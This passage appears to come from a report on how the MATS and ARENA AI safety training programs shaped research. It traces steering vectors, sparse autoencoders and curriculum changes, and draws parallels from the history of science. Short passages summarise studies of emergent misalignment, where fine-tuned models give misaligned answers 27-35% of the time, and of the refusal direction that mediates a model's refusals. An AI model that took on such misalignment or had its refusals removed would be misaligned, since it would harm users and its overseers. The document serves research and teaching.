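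If one value is 2.0 on "Love" and 0.5 on "Hate", the difference is 1.5, and a strength of 4 adds 4 × 1.5 = 6 to that value. GPT-2-XL has 1,600 such values for each token at each layer, and the method shifts all 1,600 together. Given the prompt "I hate you because", the ordinary model continued "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen", while the steered model continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

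Adding a vector for weddings at the best layer made more than 90% of the model's completions mention weddings, compared with about 2% normally. Practical gains were smaller. On 1,000 prompts that tend to draw out offensive text, steering lowered the average toxicity score of Meta's OPT model from 0.134 to 0.112, but it also made the text less fluent. In the newer LLaMA-3, toxicity fell by only about 5%.

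Much of this was not new. Subramani and colleagues had coined the term "steering vector" in 2022, but they ran a separate search for each vector. Image researchers had already made faces in pictures smile by adding a direction to a model's internal values. Turner and colleagues showed that the difference between as few as two prompts could provide a steering vector without training or search, so anyone who could load the model could try the method.

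MATS deserves some of the credit for steering vectors, though it is hard to say how much. Turner might well have pursued the idea without fellows, though more slowly. Another group independently developed a similar method, inference-time intervention, and published it in June 2023, so the field would probably have had something like steering vectors that year even without MATS.

Fellows in other streams soon worked with the same idea. According to MATS, Nina Panickssery joined the summer 2023 cohort under another mentor, Evan Hubinger, and published a paper on steering Llama 2 that won an award at a major language-processing conference. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues found a single direction that captures most of the difference between positive and negative sentiment. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, by Chalnev, Siu and Conmy, uses one interpretability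 tool to measure the side effects of another. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues used directions that represent unwanted concepts to control what a model learns from further training. Fellows co-wrote all four papers.

A MATS team helped invent steering, and within about two years it had become a recipe: choose a concept, find its direction, add or remove it, and measure what changes. The later papers still contain new findings, and steering has also failed in some uses. At Google DeepMind, Turner and a colleague tried and failed to raise Gemini's benchmark scores with it.

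### Fellows' part in other discoveries

Four more results have clear ties to MATS. MATS identifies which authors of its papers were fellows:

| Method or finding | First published | Fellows among the authors |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vectors in language models | May 2023 | 3 of 7 |
| Sparse autoencoders for language models | September 2023 | 1 of 5 |
| The refusal direction | April 2024 | 2 of 7 |
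| Emergent misalignment | February 2025 | 1 of 8 |
| Subliminal learning | July 2025 | Lead author was a former fellow |

Fellows fill seven of the 27 author places in the first four rows, but a count of names can't show who had the ideas. The fellows' share of the credit may be largest for the refusal direction. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) found that a chat model's refusal of harmful requests depends on one direction in its activations. Andy Arditi, the lead author, did the work as a fellow in Neel Nanda's winter 2023-24 stream. That stream taught mostly standard techniques, so the result is a good counterexample to the view that such training leads only to routine papers, although it closely fits the stream's existing interests.

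The two most recent results are less closely tied to MATS. Daniel Tan was the only fellow among the eight people who reported emergent misalignment. Alex Cloud led the work on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. Turner and Cloud write that Cloud had been a fellow in MATS's sixth cohort, then became a co-mentor and took a job at Anthropic. Subliminal learning is therefore better evidence of what alumni go on to do than of what fellows invent during the program.

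Emergent misalignment, a finding from 2025, has already become a standard test case. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three versions of a model, with extra training on medical, financial or sports material, by asking each of them 168 questions on other subjects, eight times per question. The models gave misaligned answers 27% to 35% of the time. As the title suggests, the paper then looked for a shared circuit, a form of conclusion that ARENA's students have learned for years.

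Trainees have clearly helped to invent new methods, but the five best-known results belong to two families. Steering vectors, sparse autoencoders and the refusal direction all rest on the idea that a model represents a concept as a direction in its internal values. Researchers found emergent misalignment and subliminal learning by giving a model narrow training and checking what else it had learned. Later fellows also learned these methods from people who had helped to create them. Rocket and colleagues list Turner, Nanda and Lee Sharkey (who worked on the sparse autoencoder paper) among the seven mentors who returned in winter 2023-24.

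Less famous projects look more varied. In one that MATS lists from October 2026, Tom Kimpson and two colleagues showed how an inspector could detect the secret training of a large AI model from a data center's power use. Training repeats the same steps, which produces a rhythm in the power supply. On simulated data, their method caught at least 96% of training runs whose operators did not try to hide them, with a false alarm rate of 1%. In another project, from November 2026, researchers set traps for AI agents that attack computer systems and used the agents' behavior to identify which of 15 models was behind an attack, with an average accuracy of about 90%. Neither project is close to anything in ARENA's main exercises.

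A handful of successes is also weak evidence about the typical fellow. Still, the program's record rules out the strongest version of the narrowing view, that people who learn standard methods can only repeat them.

### The history of sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an example of a new method that many trainees took up and that then disappointed. The idea is older than MATS, since neuroscientists were using a similar technique in the 1990s. In 2022, Sharkey and two colleagues proposed using SAEs to separate the overlapping features inside a neural network.

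Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, tested this on two small language models. An SAE takes the list of internal values at one point in a model, x, turns it into a longer list of feature activations, c, and tries to rebuild the original from them. Training minimizes

loss = (squared error of the rebuilt values) + α × (sum of the feature activations)

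The second term penalizes the SAE for every feature it uses. In one of the main tests α was 0.00086, so a feature with an activation of 10 added a penalty of 0.0086 and was worth using only if it reduced the squared error by more than that. With a larger α, fewer features are active at once, which makes them easier to interpret but makes the reconstruction less accurate.

To find out whether people could understand the features, the researchers had a language model read text that activated a feature and describe the feature. The model then used the description to predict how strongly the feature would respond to other text. The feature's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual responses. The first five features in one layer scored 0.33, -0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19, and the best of these responded to the number 5. On average, SAE features scored well above single neurons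 and other alternatives in the early layers. The advantage shrank in later layers and nearly disappeared in the last one.

Cunningham and colleagues also applied activation patching to indirect object identification, the task of completing sentences like the one about Anna and Tom. Patching SAE features changed the model's answer with fewer edits than patching components found by a standard statistical method. They chose the task because other researchers had already studied it, and they used an algorithm by Arthur Conmy and colleagues to select which features to patch. They rated the features' readability with a score from OpenAI. Testing the new tool on a familiar task with familiar measures made the result easy to compare with earlier work, but it also meant that the first tests gave little evidence about whether SAEs would help with a practical safety problem.

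The method spread quickly. Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, its own paper on SAEs, in October 2023, and Nanda's trainees were reading it by the end of the year. ARENA's 2023 syllabus predates both papers, but the program later added exercises on SAEs. Researchers then proposed several improvements, including gated SAEs and BatchTopK SAEs in 2024. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes another design, which learns broad and specific features together. Nanda helped with all three designs, and Adam Karvonen, a MATS fellow, worked on the last.

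Serious doubts about SAEs appeared in early 2025. In January, researchers at Stanford published a benchmark for detecting concepts in a model and steering it, on which even simple methods beat SAEs. In February, Patrick Leask, Bart Bussmann and colleagues argued that SAEs don't find a single definitive set of features. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025), which also tests how reliable the features are, cites their critique. In March, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind reported that SAEs had done worse than ordinary linear probes at recognizing unfamiliar kinds of harmful requests, and decided to give SAEs a lower priority. In late 2025, as *Transformer* reported, the company pulled back from some of its other mechanistic interpretability work.

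Researchers are still developing SAEs. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) called them "a valuable tool" in June and presented a new version by participants in the company's fellowship. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) proposes another. Basic questions remain open. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), from October, warns in its subtitle that "functional behavior does not guarantee feature reproducibility", meaning that an SAE can do its job well and still find features that a second SAE would not. In 2026, SAEs are one useful tool among several, though many people hoped for much more in 2023.

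There is good evidence that people from the training programs exposed the limits of this wave. The February 2025 critique's authors included Nanda, Sharkey and Curt Tigges, a former MATS fellow. Sharkey had helped start this line of work, and Leask and Bussmann had designed BatchTopK SAEs with Nanda only two months earlier. The people who knew the method best were among the first to publish its weaknesses, and only 18 months passed between the paper by Cunningham and colleagues and Google DeepMind's change of direction.

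The most damaging results came from comparing sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with simple methods such as linear probes, and researchers could have run those comparisons in 2023. Linear probes were already old by then, and academics in language processing had come to insist on good baselines. A community with more people from other backgrounds might have asked sooner whether SAEs were better than these simpler methods. The programs supplied many of the people who worked on SAEs, which probably both increased the amount of SAE research and sped up criticism once the right tests began.

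MATS could check whether it prolonged the wave of research on SAEs by using its list of publications to count the SAE papers published each quarter by fellows and by everyone else. The program prolonged the wave if fellows kept working on SAEs when other researchers moved on after March 2025, but not if fellows moved on at the same time or earlier. The count should separate papers that test SAEs from papers that only use them, since a rise in critical papers would be a good sign.

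ARENA still taught SAEs in June 2026, 15 months after Google DeepMind's negative results. This may make sense, because students who skipped SAEs would find attribution graphs, which ARENA added in 2026, harder to understand. These graphs show how features influence one another as a model produces an answer, and they are usually built with a close relative of the SAE. But an exercise that ends with a satisfying, readable feature can lead students to overrate SAEs. ARENA could add a final step in which students compare their SAE with a linear probe on a practical task.

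### ARENA's syllabus in 2023 and 2026

O’Rourke and McDougall were open about ARENA's influence on what newcomers choose. They wrote in 2023 that mechanistic interpretability was popular with new researchers partly because of "the abundance of educational material from programs like ARENA". They thought the course should be "a lot more balanced" and planned to give other areas more attention. The timetables show how far it has moved:

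| Subject | Summer 2023 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network basics | 5 days | 5 days (optional) |
| Transformers and interpretability | 8 days | 5 days |
| Reinforcement learning | 7 days | 5 days |
| Training at scale | 4 days | – |
| Evaluations | – | 5 days |
| Total before the capstone | 24 days | 20 days |

Interpretability fell from a third to a quarter of the taught days, while its week kept gaining material, including SAEs, activation oracles and attribution graphs. This helps explain why some ARENA 8.0 participants got through only about half of the material.

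The core of the course has hardly changed. Students still build neural networks and a transformer from scratch, study the transformer with TransformerLens, and write a DQN agent, a PPO agent and a version of RLHF. They no longer spend four days on how to train a model across many computers. Participants rated that chapter poorly in 2023, and O'Rourke and McDougall decided to move its most important parts into other chapters. Keeping the rest makes sense, because transformers still underlie language models and people will need PPO or something like it as long as they train models with rewards.

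ARENA's curriculum changes in bursts. The September 2025 and January 2026 rounds had essentially the same structure as the round before them, apart from small changes such as moving the exercises on agents to the Inspect library. Just after the January round, ARENA completed what it called the largest expansion of its materials so far. Callum McDougall wrote the new Alignment Science chapter, which covers emergent misalignment, investigator agents and thought anchors (the sentences in a model's written reasoning that most affect the rest of it). The new interpretability material includes activation oracles, language models that answer questions about another model's internal activations.

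ARENA finished these exercises soon after February 6, 2026, and the first cohort to use them in person was ARENA 8.0 in June. Taking the end of February as the completion date gives these approximate delays:

| Topic | First published | Delay to exercise | Delay to first class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | February 2025 | 12 months | 16 months |
| Attribution graphs | March 2025 | 11 months | 15 months |
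| Thought anchors | June 2025 | 8 months | 12 months |
| Activation oracles | December 2025 | 2 months | 6 months |
| Investigator agents | October 2024 to October 2025 | 4–16 months | 8–20 months |

Investigator agents have no single starting date. The research organization Transluce described an early version in October 2024, and Anthropic released Petri, a widely used tool of this kind, a year later. With either date, the typical exercise appeared 8 to 11 months after the research, and the typical class took place 12 to 15 months after it.

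That is fast for a course, but it is longer than a whole MATS fellowship, so a newcomer who wants to work on the newest methods has to learn them from a mentor or a paper. ARENA's capstone projects and talks can cover new work sooner than its exercises do. The 2023 capstone on truthfulness used inference-time intervention within weeks of that method's publication. Another capstone from the same round studied the maze network that Turner's MATS team had worked on a few months earlier. Tan spoke to ARENA's participants in September 2025, about five months before the exercises on emergent misalignment were ready.

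A delay of about a year has the advantage of giving other researchers time to test a result before hundreds of students learn it. A year wouldn't have been long enough for SAEs, whose worst results came after 18 months. The exercises on activation oracles appeared only about two months after the research, so they are the most likely to need revision.

The table leaves out topics that never reached the syllabus, so it makes ARENA look quicker to add new material than it is. In 2023 O'Rourke and McDougall hoped to cover adversarial attacks, evaluations and scalable oversight. They held back because they wanted help from experts and worried that good teaching materials might also help people make AI more capable. Evaluations now have their own week, but scalable oversight still has no chapter. Participants in ARENA 8.0 often requested scalable oversight, red teaming (attacking a model to find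 its weaknesses), more depth on AI control, and ways of working with AI coding agents. Others wanted material on model organisms, jailbreaks, debate between models, and evaluations based on cognitive science. Only AI control, model organisms and some of the work with agents overlap much with what ARENA already teaches.

One participant asked whether ARENA should put less emphasis on mechanistic interpretability now that priorities in the industry have shifted. In September 2025, however, some participants suggested spending two weeks on the subject instead of one. It was the favorite subject of 15 out of 29 participants in January 2026 and of 9 out of 26 five months later, though groups this small can differ by that much by chance.

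Industry priorities alone are a poor reason to cut a subject. If ARENA followed them, employers would have more influence over what newcomers learn, which is one of the critics' main complaints. Evidence that a method works badly is a much better reason, and the SAE results provide some. But those results count against only one tool, and the same week of the course also covers linear probes, which did better in those tests.

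ARENA has added far more material than it has removed, and McDougall has written much of the new content while working at Google DeepMind. In early 2026, ARENA said it hoped to hire a full-time content developer that year. That person could shorten the delays, but their background may matter more than their speed. An interpretability researcher would find it easiest to write more interpretability exercises, while someone who has worked on scalable oversight could fill the gap ARENA identified in 2023.

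## What earlier sciences show about training and variety of methods

ARENA and MATS are only a few years old, so their records can't show how standard training affects a field over decades. Older sciences have longer records, although most of their training lasted years rather than weeks.

### Kuhn's case for narrow training

In 1959 Thomas Kuhn spoke at a University of Utah conference on identifying scientific talent, where psychologists praised divergent thinking, the freedom to go off in many directions. Kuhn replied in his talk, "The Essential Tension", that science depends just as much on convergent thinking, in which people trained in one tradition work on that tradition's problems. He developed the idea in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Patton argues in *Kuhn, Pedagogy, and Practice* that the education of scientists is a key element of Kuhn's account.

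Kuhn observed that science students mostly solve textbook problems modeled on solved examples and seldom read the rival theories that their textbook replaced. They come to share precise expectations, so they notice when a result violates them. They also don't give up a theory at the first difficulty, but keep working on the problem until they either solve it or can no longer explain it away. Narrow training can therefore lead scientists to overturn the theory they were taught.

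Astronomers trained in Newton's theory could calculate Mercury's orbit so exactly that an unexplained drift of 43 arcseconds per century, about an eightieth of a degree, worried them. They first tried a standard explanation, an unseen planet, which had worked for Uranus and led them to Neptune. This failed for Mercury, and in 1915 Einstein explained the drift with general relativity. Someone with only a rough idea of where Mercury should be would not have found the drift.

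Kuhn was writing about mature sciences. Taber (2020), in *Negotiating the Essential Tension*, says that research students in physics rarely have to discuss the philosophical basis of their work because they join a tradition that has already settled such questions. Kuhn contrasted this with early research on electricity, when rival schools kept arguing about fundamentals. In his history, one school ended these arguments with an achievement impressive enough to win over the next generation, and he didn't think a course could end them. *Essential Tensions in Twenty-First-Century Science* (2024) points out that his argument also assumes individuals working within isolated disciplines. Alignment researchers, however, often work in teams and borrow from several disciplines.

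Alignment research has exemplars but few precise expectations. An ARENA student knows what her plot for the sentence about Anna and Tom should look like, but no theory predicts what she should find in a different model. If a chatbot gives in to its users' mistakes 18% of the time instead of 5%, that contradicts no theory. Computational mechanics came closer to Kuhn's picture, because it predicted a pattern that researchers could have failed to find.

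Specialists helped expose the weaknesses of sparse autoencoders, much as Kuhn would have expected, but the comparison with simple probes didn't depend on specialist training. Where expectations are this loose, rigid training may make researchers resist new ideas, as Kuhn accepted it would, without providing much of the benefit that he thought justified that resistance.

### Feynman diagrams

A standard tool can also outlast the theory and the problem it came with. The historian David Kaiser describes such a case in *Drawing Theories Apart* (2005), his history of Feynman diagrams.

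Richard Feynman presented his diagrams to a small group of leading physicists in Pennsylvania in the spring of 1948, and most of them couldn't follow him. He was trying to calculate how electrons interact with light, which requires adding up infinitely many terms, and physicists easily lost track of them. Feynman drew a small picture for each term, with lines for particles and points where one particle emits or absorbs another. Each line and point translates into a piece of the formula. Each further exchange of a particle of light makes a term roughly 137 times smaller, so a physicist can draw the few simplest diagrams and ignore the rest.

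Freeman Dyson, a younger physicist who had spent long hours talking with Feynman, worked out explicit rules for the diagrams and published them in 1949. At the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, he also coached other young researchers in using the diagrams, and they then took jobs around the country and taught their own students. Kaiser calls this a "postdoc cascade". In the early years, hardly anyone learned to use the diagrams from the published papers alone. Soviet physicists could read the same papers but had little contact with people who used the diagrams, and began using them several years later.

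Written materials teach methods better now. A physicist who misread Dyson's rules in 1949 might not find out for months, whereas someone who misuses TransformerLens often gets an error message or fails one of ARENA's tests. So a method in alignment research can probably spread further without personal contact than Feynman diagrams could. Kaiser's history is a better guide to skills that still have no tests, such as recognizing a suspicious plot.

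As the diagrams spread, their uses changed. Many young physicists applied them to the forces inside the atomic nucleus, where each further exchange makes a term more than ten times larger instead of 137 times smaller, so adding up the simplest diagrams is meaningless. In late 1951, Feynman warned Enrico Fermi not to believe any such calculation that used the diagrams. Physicists kept drawing them but increasingly used them for other purposes, such as working out which processes were possible. Students drew and interpreted them much as their advisers did, so departments developed different habits. By the early 1960s Geoffrey Chew, at Berkeley, was using the diagrams in a program meant to replace the theory from which Dyson had derived them.

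Critics who count how many trainees use the same tool may therefore overestimate how alike their research is. Researchers first used steering vectors to change a model's tone, and now also use them to study refusal and control what a model learns. But physicists took more than ten years to adapt the diagrams from Feynman's problem to Chew's, and they had whole careers in which to do it. They also had a reason to adapt them, because the standard calculation visibly failed on the new problem. An alignment researcher who applies a method where it doesn't work may get a plausible graph and never discover the mistake.

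### The phage course

The closest historical parallel to ARENA is a summer course that Max Delbrück, a physicist turned biologist, first taught in 1945 at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory on Long Island. It lasted about three weeks and ran every summer until 1970. Delbrück wanted to attract people, especially physicists, to studying bacteriophages (phages), the viruses that infect bacteria. He hoped such simple organisms would reveal how genes copy themselves.

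A year earlier, Delbrück had persuaded his colleagues to concentrate on seven phages, named T1 to T7, and to grow them on one strain of the bacterium *E. coli* under the same conditions. Biologists call this agreement the phage treaty. Until then, researchers had mostly worked with their own phages, and when their results differed, nobody could tell whether the difference came from the experiments or the phages.

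Students in the course learned to count viruses that they couldn't see. They diluted a sample, mixed a little of it with bacteria and spread the mixture on a plate. The bacteria grew into a cloudy layer, with a clear spot wherever one phage had multiplied and killed its neighbors. Suppose a student diluted a sample ten million times, plated 0.1 milliliters and counted 60 spots. The original sample then contained

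60 / (0.1 × 10⁻⁷) = 6 × 10⁹ phages per milliliter

She had her answer the next day and needed no expensive equipment or much knowledge of biology. By repeating the count every few minutes after an infection, she could also find out how long a phage took to multiply and how many offspring it had.

Some newcomers soon went well beyond these exercises. Leo Szilard, a nuclear physicist, took the course in 1947 with Aaron Novick, and the two later built the chemostat, a device that keeps bacteria growing at a steady rate. Seymour Benzer, who had worked on semiconductors, took it in 1948. In the 1950s he used mutants of T4, one of the treaty phages, to map the inside of a single gene. Their careers are strong evidence that people can spend a few weeks learning standard methods and still go on to ask new questions.

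The treaty also hid an important phenomenon called lysogeny, in which a phage lies dormant inside a bacterium and passes to the bacterium's descendants along with its genes. Nobody could have found lysogeny by studying the T phages, which kill the bacteria they infect, and Delbrück doubted that it was real. André Lwoff, who worked in Paris with a different bacterium and a different phage, showed that it was real around 1950. Benzer's map later depended on it, because he recognized his mutants by their failure to grow on bacteria that carried a dormant phage.

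Research on GPT-2 small has similar blind spots. The model was never trained to act as an assistant, so it doesn't refuse harmful requests, and Arditi and colleagues could not have found the refusal direction in it. The phage group's blind spot did limited harm because Lwoff's group was working on something else and Benzer went to Paris to work with them. Relying on a shared model is safer for alignment research if some researchers keep using other models and the two groups talk to each other.

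We can learn less from Benzer's record about what three weeks can do on their own, because he already had a doctorate in physics and spent several years in leading phage laboratories after the course. Many ARENA participants who go on to MATS have a similar path, but someone who takes the course and then struggles to find a mentor does not. Historians also remember Benzer and Szilard because they succeeded, and nobody tracked similar physicists who did not take the course.

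### Doctors at the National Institutes of Health

One study, *Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research* (Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness, 2019), does have a comparison group. During the Vietnam War, young American doctors could fulfill their military service by doing research at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency. Many applied mainly to avoid being sent to war. The study covers 3,075 men who applied between 1965 and 1975 and reached the interview. Of these, 1,929 entered the program, usually for two or three years, and 1,146 did not.

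The doctors who got in already had stronger records. To correct for this, Azoulay and colleagues used each man's medical school, honors, publications and other details to estimate his chance, p, of entering the program. They then gave more weight to men whose outcome was unlikely. In the basic version of the method, someone who entered counts 1/p times and someone who didn't counts 1/(1 − p) times. Among men who didn't get in, one who had an 80% chance counts 1/0.2 = 5 times, while one who had a 20% chance counts only 1/0.8 = 1.25 times. The weighted groups then have similar records, as far as the researchers could measure them.

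With these weights, the program raised the number of papers a doctor published after training by about 68%. It also made him 15 to 21 percentage points more likely to start in a research job, depending on the estimation method. These two results overlap, since doctors who only treat patients seldom publish. Among men who started in research jobs, the difference in publications was much smaller. Much of the program's effect was to get doctors into research and keep them there, which may also be true of MATS.

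The program also had a lasting effect on how its graduates did research. NIH had built its laboratories next to its hospital wards and encouraged doctors to take questions from patients to the laboratory and bring results back. For the rest of their careers, the program's graduates did more laboratory work than the other applicants, a difference that remained after weighting. Molecular biology techniques appeared in 26% of the graduates' articles, compared with 16% of the other applicants' articles. The graduates' clinical trials also drew more often on research that linked a disease to laboratory findings. There is weaker evidence that they did more of this linking research themselves.

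One of NIH's senior scientists had stressed that trainees should work on problems of their own choice. A program can evidently shape people's methods for decades while leaving them free to choose their questions. The program also influenced doctors who never attended it, because American medical schools were expanding quickly and NIH graduates rose to senior positions in them, where their way of working became a model for training others. Azoulay and colleagues later added that the graduates mentored more people who became successful researchers. Alignment research is growing at least as fast, so the habits of MATS's early fellows could spread in the same way.

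The interviewers may have noticed promise that no record showed, in which case the program's effect is overstated. The researchers had hoped to use the draft lottery as a natural experiment, but men whose numbers were called were no more likely to enter the program. The effect was at least as large among the 1,829 applicants who had published nothing before they applied, which is somewhat reassuring.

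NIH differed from MATS mainly in length. Only 12 men left NIH within a year, too few to draw conclusions about short stays. Doctors who stayed for two years later published 48% more than those who didn't attend, and doctors who stayed for three years or more published 101% more. Some of the gap between the two-year and three-year groups probably arose because the most promising men stayed longest. But if even half of it is an effect of the extra time, ten weeks at MATS should have a much smaller effect than NIH did, and the extension of 6 to 12 months may matter more than the initial program.

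### Students who leave their mentors' topics

Researchers have studied whether students do better by staying close to what their mentors taught them. Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, used records of 37,157 scientists in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics, who published almost 1.2 million papers between 1960 and 2017. To separate a mentor's influence from the tendency of famous mentors to attract talented students, they formed groups of six mentors. The mentors in each group matched on 11 measures, including citations, number of students and university rank, but only one of them later won a scientific prize.

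Students who graduated before their mentor won the prize couldn't have chosen the mentor because of it, and their first jobs were at universities ranked about the same as those of the other students. Still, they were 5.2 times as likely to win a prize, or 2.1 times after adjustment for other differences, such as their own citations. Ma and colleagues suggest that these mentors passed on tacit knowledge, meaning skills that are hard to write down, such as how to choose a problem and frame a question.

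Students were more likely to win prizes if their topics differed more from their mentor's, or if they wrote a smaller share of their papers with the mentor. According to Ma and colleagues, going from no shared papers to only shared papers lowered the log odds of a prize by 1.5, which cuts the odds by about 78%.

The causation could also be reversed, since successful scientists have the money and reputation to try something new. Some people are also more independent from the start. *Should Young Computer Scientists Stop Collaborating with their Doctoral Advisors?* (2022) reports that the computer scientists who were most independent after their doctorates had written 49% of their doctoral-period papers with their adviser, compared with 61% and 69% in the two less independent groups.

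Working on topics close to an adviser's can help scientists in the short run. In *Advisor–Advisee Research Overlap and Its Implications for Scientists’ Early-Career Performance*, Ding, Liu and colleagues followed 11,289 new biomedical faculty members through their first ten years. Those whose research overlapped more with their adviser's won more grants, published more and were cited more. Their early papers were no less disruptive. Ding and colleagues also credit tacit knowledge, but they think it passes on best when the student works on questions similar to the adviser's.

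Over a whole career, students seem to do best when their topics are moderately far from their mentor's. Xing, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The independence paradox in scientific careers*, analyzed about 500,000 mentor-student pairs in chemistry, neuroscience and physics. Citations were highest for students at this moderate distance and lower for those who stayed very close or went very far. Students who eventually overtook their mentors tended to begin in one of the mentor's side topics and later add topics of their own. However, the analysis of whole careers covered only people who had been active for at least 30 years, so it leaves out anyone who became independent early, failed and left science.

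The different time spans may explain some of the disagreement. Ma and colleagues found that students of future prizewinners received fewer citations than comparison students for about ten years (28 a year against 37), and then overtook them. An evaluation of MATS fellows two years after the program could likewise favor those who stayed close to their mentors, even if the others go on to do better work.

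Exploration can benefit a field while setting back the explorer. Woo and Shibayama, in *Reproduction of Scientists*, linked 78,102 American doctoral students to 17,011 mentors. Students whose dissertations were further from their mentor's work published less on average, but they widened the range of topics that the mentor's students covered. This conflict was sharper in large groups and fast-growing fields, and alignment research is growing fast. Explorers may also benefit later. The University of Tokyo's Institute for Future Initiatives describes a study by Pauline Mattsson and Shibayama in which the creative benefits of early exploration lasted more than ten years after people had changed topics.

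All these students had years with a mentor, and most of the studies measure success by citations, which are a poor guide to whether research makes AI safer. A fellow with ten weeks can't master her mentor's main topic and then leave it. But her mentor could give her a question from the edge of the agenda, much like the side topics in which the most successful students in Xing and colleagues' study began.

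A MATS fellow's next mentor may matter more than her mentor in the program. *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues, 2018) found that among 18,856 biomedical researchers, postdoctoral mentors contributed more to success than graduate mentors did. A fellow who moves to a different kind of research group after MATS may therefore gain more than one who stays.

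### How successful groups can make a field conservative

Even if students benefit from leaving their mentors' topics, a field can become more conservative over time. O'Connor (2019), in *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science*, shows how this could happen without anyone choosing to play safe. O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, borrows a model in which research groups compete and reproduce somewhat like organisms:

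1. Start with 100 groups, each equally likely to be conservative or risk-taking.
2. In every round, each group attempts a project. Conservative groups succeed 80% of the time and earn 1 unit of credit for each success. Risk-taking groups succeed less often but earn more, between 2 and 20 units depending on the simulation.
3. Pick a few groups at random, for example ten, and close the oldest.
4. Pick another ten at random and let the one with the most credit produce a new group, founded by one of its students. The new group is of the same type as the old one.
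5. Repeat for 1,000 rounds.

Each risk-taking group has its own chance of success, which O'Connor sets by drawing a random number x between 0 and 1:

chance of success = 0.2x² − 0.02, or zero if that is negative

The best possible group succeeds 18% of the time, almost a third of groups never succeed, and the average success rate is about 5%. O'Connor also tried values other than 0.2, which make success more or less common. In one set of simulations, a student who starts a new risk-taking group always draws a new chance of success instead of inheriting the parent group's.

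When a risky success in these simulations earns 10 units, the average risk-taking group earns about 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 per round, well below the 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 of a conservative group. Yet each type won about equally often, because only the groups with the most credit reproduce. The best risk-takers earn up to 0.18 × 10 = 1.8 per round, so the many failures at the bottom make little difference.

The outcome also depends on how easily success can be passed on. A student from a group that documents new species of newt can go on to document more, but a student of Einstein may not match his success. In another set of simulations, O'Connor varies the probability that a student inherits the parent group's chance of success. A risky success now earns only 7 units. The best group earns an average of 0.18 × 7 = 1.26 per round, as does a student who inherits its chance of success. A student who draws a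 new chance averages only about 0.05 × 7 = 0.35, less than half of what a conservative group earns. Conservative groups usually take over when few students inherit their group's chance of success. As more students inherit it, risk-taking groups take over more often.

Risk-taking can recover if its successes earn more credit, if funders and reviewers make success more likely, or if students can inherit more of it. Surprisingly, fiercer competition also helps. When the most successful of 50 groups reproduces instead of the most successful of five, the winner is more likely to be a lucky or brilliant risk-taker. O'Connor warns against relying on this, because her model leaves out young researchers who must publish quickly to get a job. Richard Ngo's complaint about MATS concerned this kind of pressure.

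O'Connor offers the model as an account of how a field could become conservative, not as evidence that any field has. *A genealogical approach to academic success* (Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck, 2020) provides some evidence for the pattern of a few large successes among many failures. It studied more than 95,000 scientists, mostly in mathematics, and found that those whose doctoral supervisors came from more varied specialties were more likely to train many students later, but also more likely to train none.

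Several of the model's assumptions fit alignment research poorly. In the model, the number of groups is fixed, so one can grow only if another closes, but the alignment field is expanding. Groups in the model also never change type, while alignment researchers often do. Finally, MATS's staff and advisors choose mentors deliberately, and can reserve a place for an unusual agenda that has earned little credit so far.

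The part about inheritance fits much better, and short programs probably make the problem worse. In ten weeks a fellow can learn a research method well enough to repeat it, but she can hardly absorb the judgment that led her mentor to a risky idea. When she starts her own group, she passes on the method but perhaps not the judgment.

However, a risky idea that succeeds can become easy for others to learn once someone turns it into a method. Feynman's diagrams baffled most of his first audience, but they spread after Dyson wrote down the rules and taught them to people who would teach others. Alex Turner's maze experiment became a recipe in much the same way. Programs that look for new research directions could also fund this step by giving someone other than the inventor a few months to work out how to use the idea and teach it to the next group.

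## What training in standard methods is worth when AI systems can carry them out

Once someone has turned an idea into a step-by-step method, people can learn it quickly, but AI systems can also carry it out. Current models write and debug the kind of code that ARENA's students write by hand. A newcomer about to spend five weeks on the exercises may reasonably wonder whether employers will still want those skills when she looks for a job.

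### What employers expected in late 2025

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mostly about technical AI safety. MATS divides the people these organizations need into Iterators, who run experiments on existing agendas, Connectors, who create new agendas, and Amplifiers, who support other people's research, for example by managing projects. Employers strongly preferred Iterators at the time, and demand for Amplifiers was growing. But most technical organizations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the daily experimental work. Employers also expected to need fewer junior people to carry out technical work within two to five years.

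Without checking formally, Teichman had the impression that the three types in MATS's 2024 report on talent needs still made sense but that their relative value was shifting. Previously, one Connector typically founded an organization and everyone else iterated on that person's agenda. By late 2025, AI companies still wanted Iterators but admitted that AI would largely replace their skills within a few years, so the companies were looking for Iterators with exceptional research taste.

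Teichman calls the report "a synthesis of interview impressions, not a quantitative study", and does not give the number of people who held each view. The forecasts also came mostly from senior people, who may be inclined to think that skills like theirs will last.

The interviewees' observations about their own teams are probably more reliable. They said that experienced engineers got much more out of AI tools because they noticed when the code was badly designed. Junior engineers often accepted bad code uncritically, and someone had to rewrite it later. Organizations were also short of senior people to supervise newcomers, so they hired people who needed little supervision. This is awkward for newcomers, because people usually become senior by spending years in the kind of job that employers expect to cut.

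### What AI systems could do a year later

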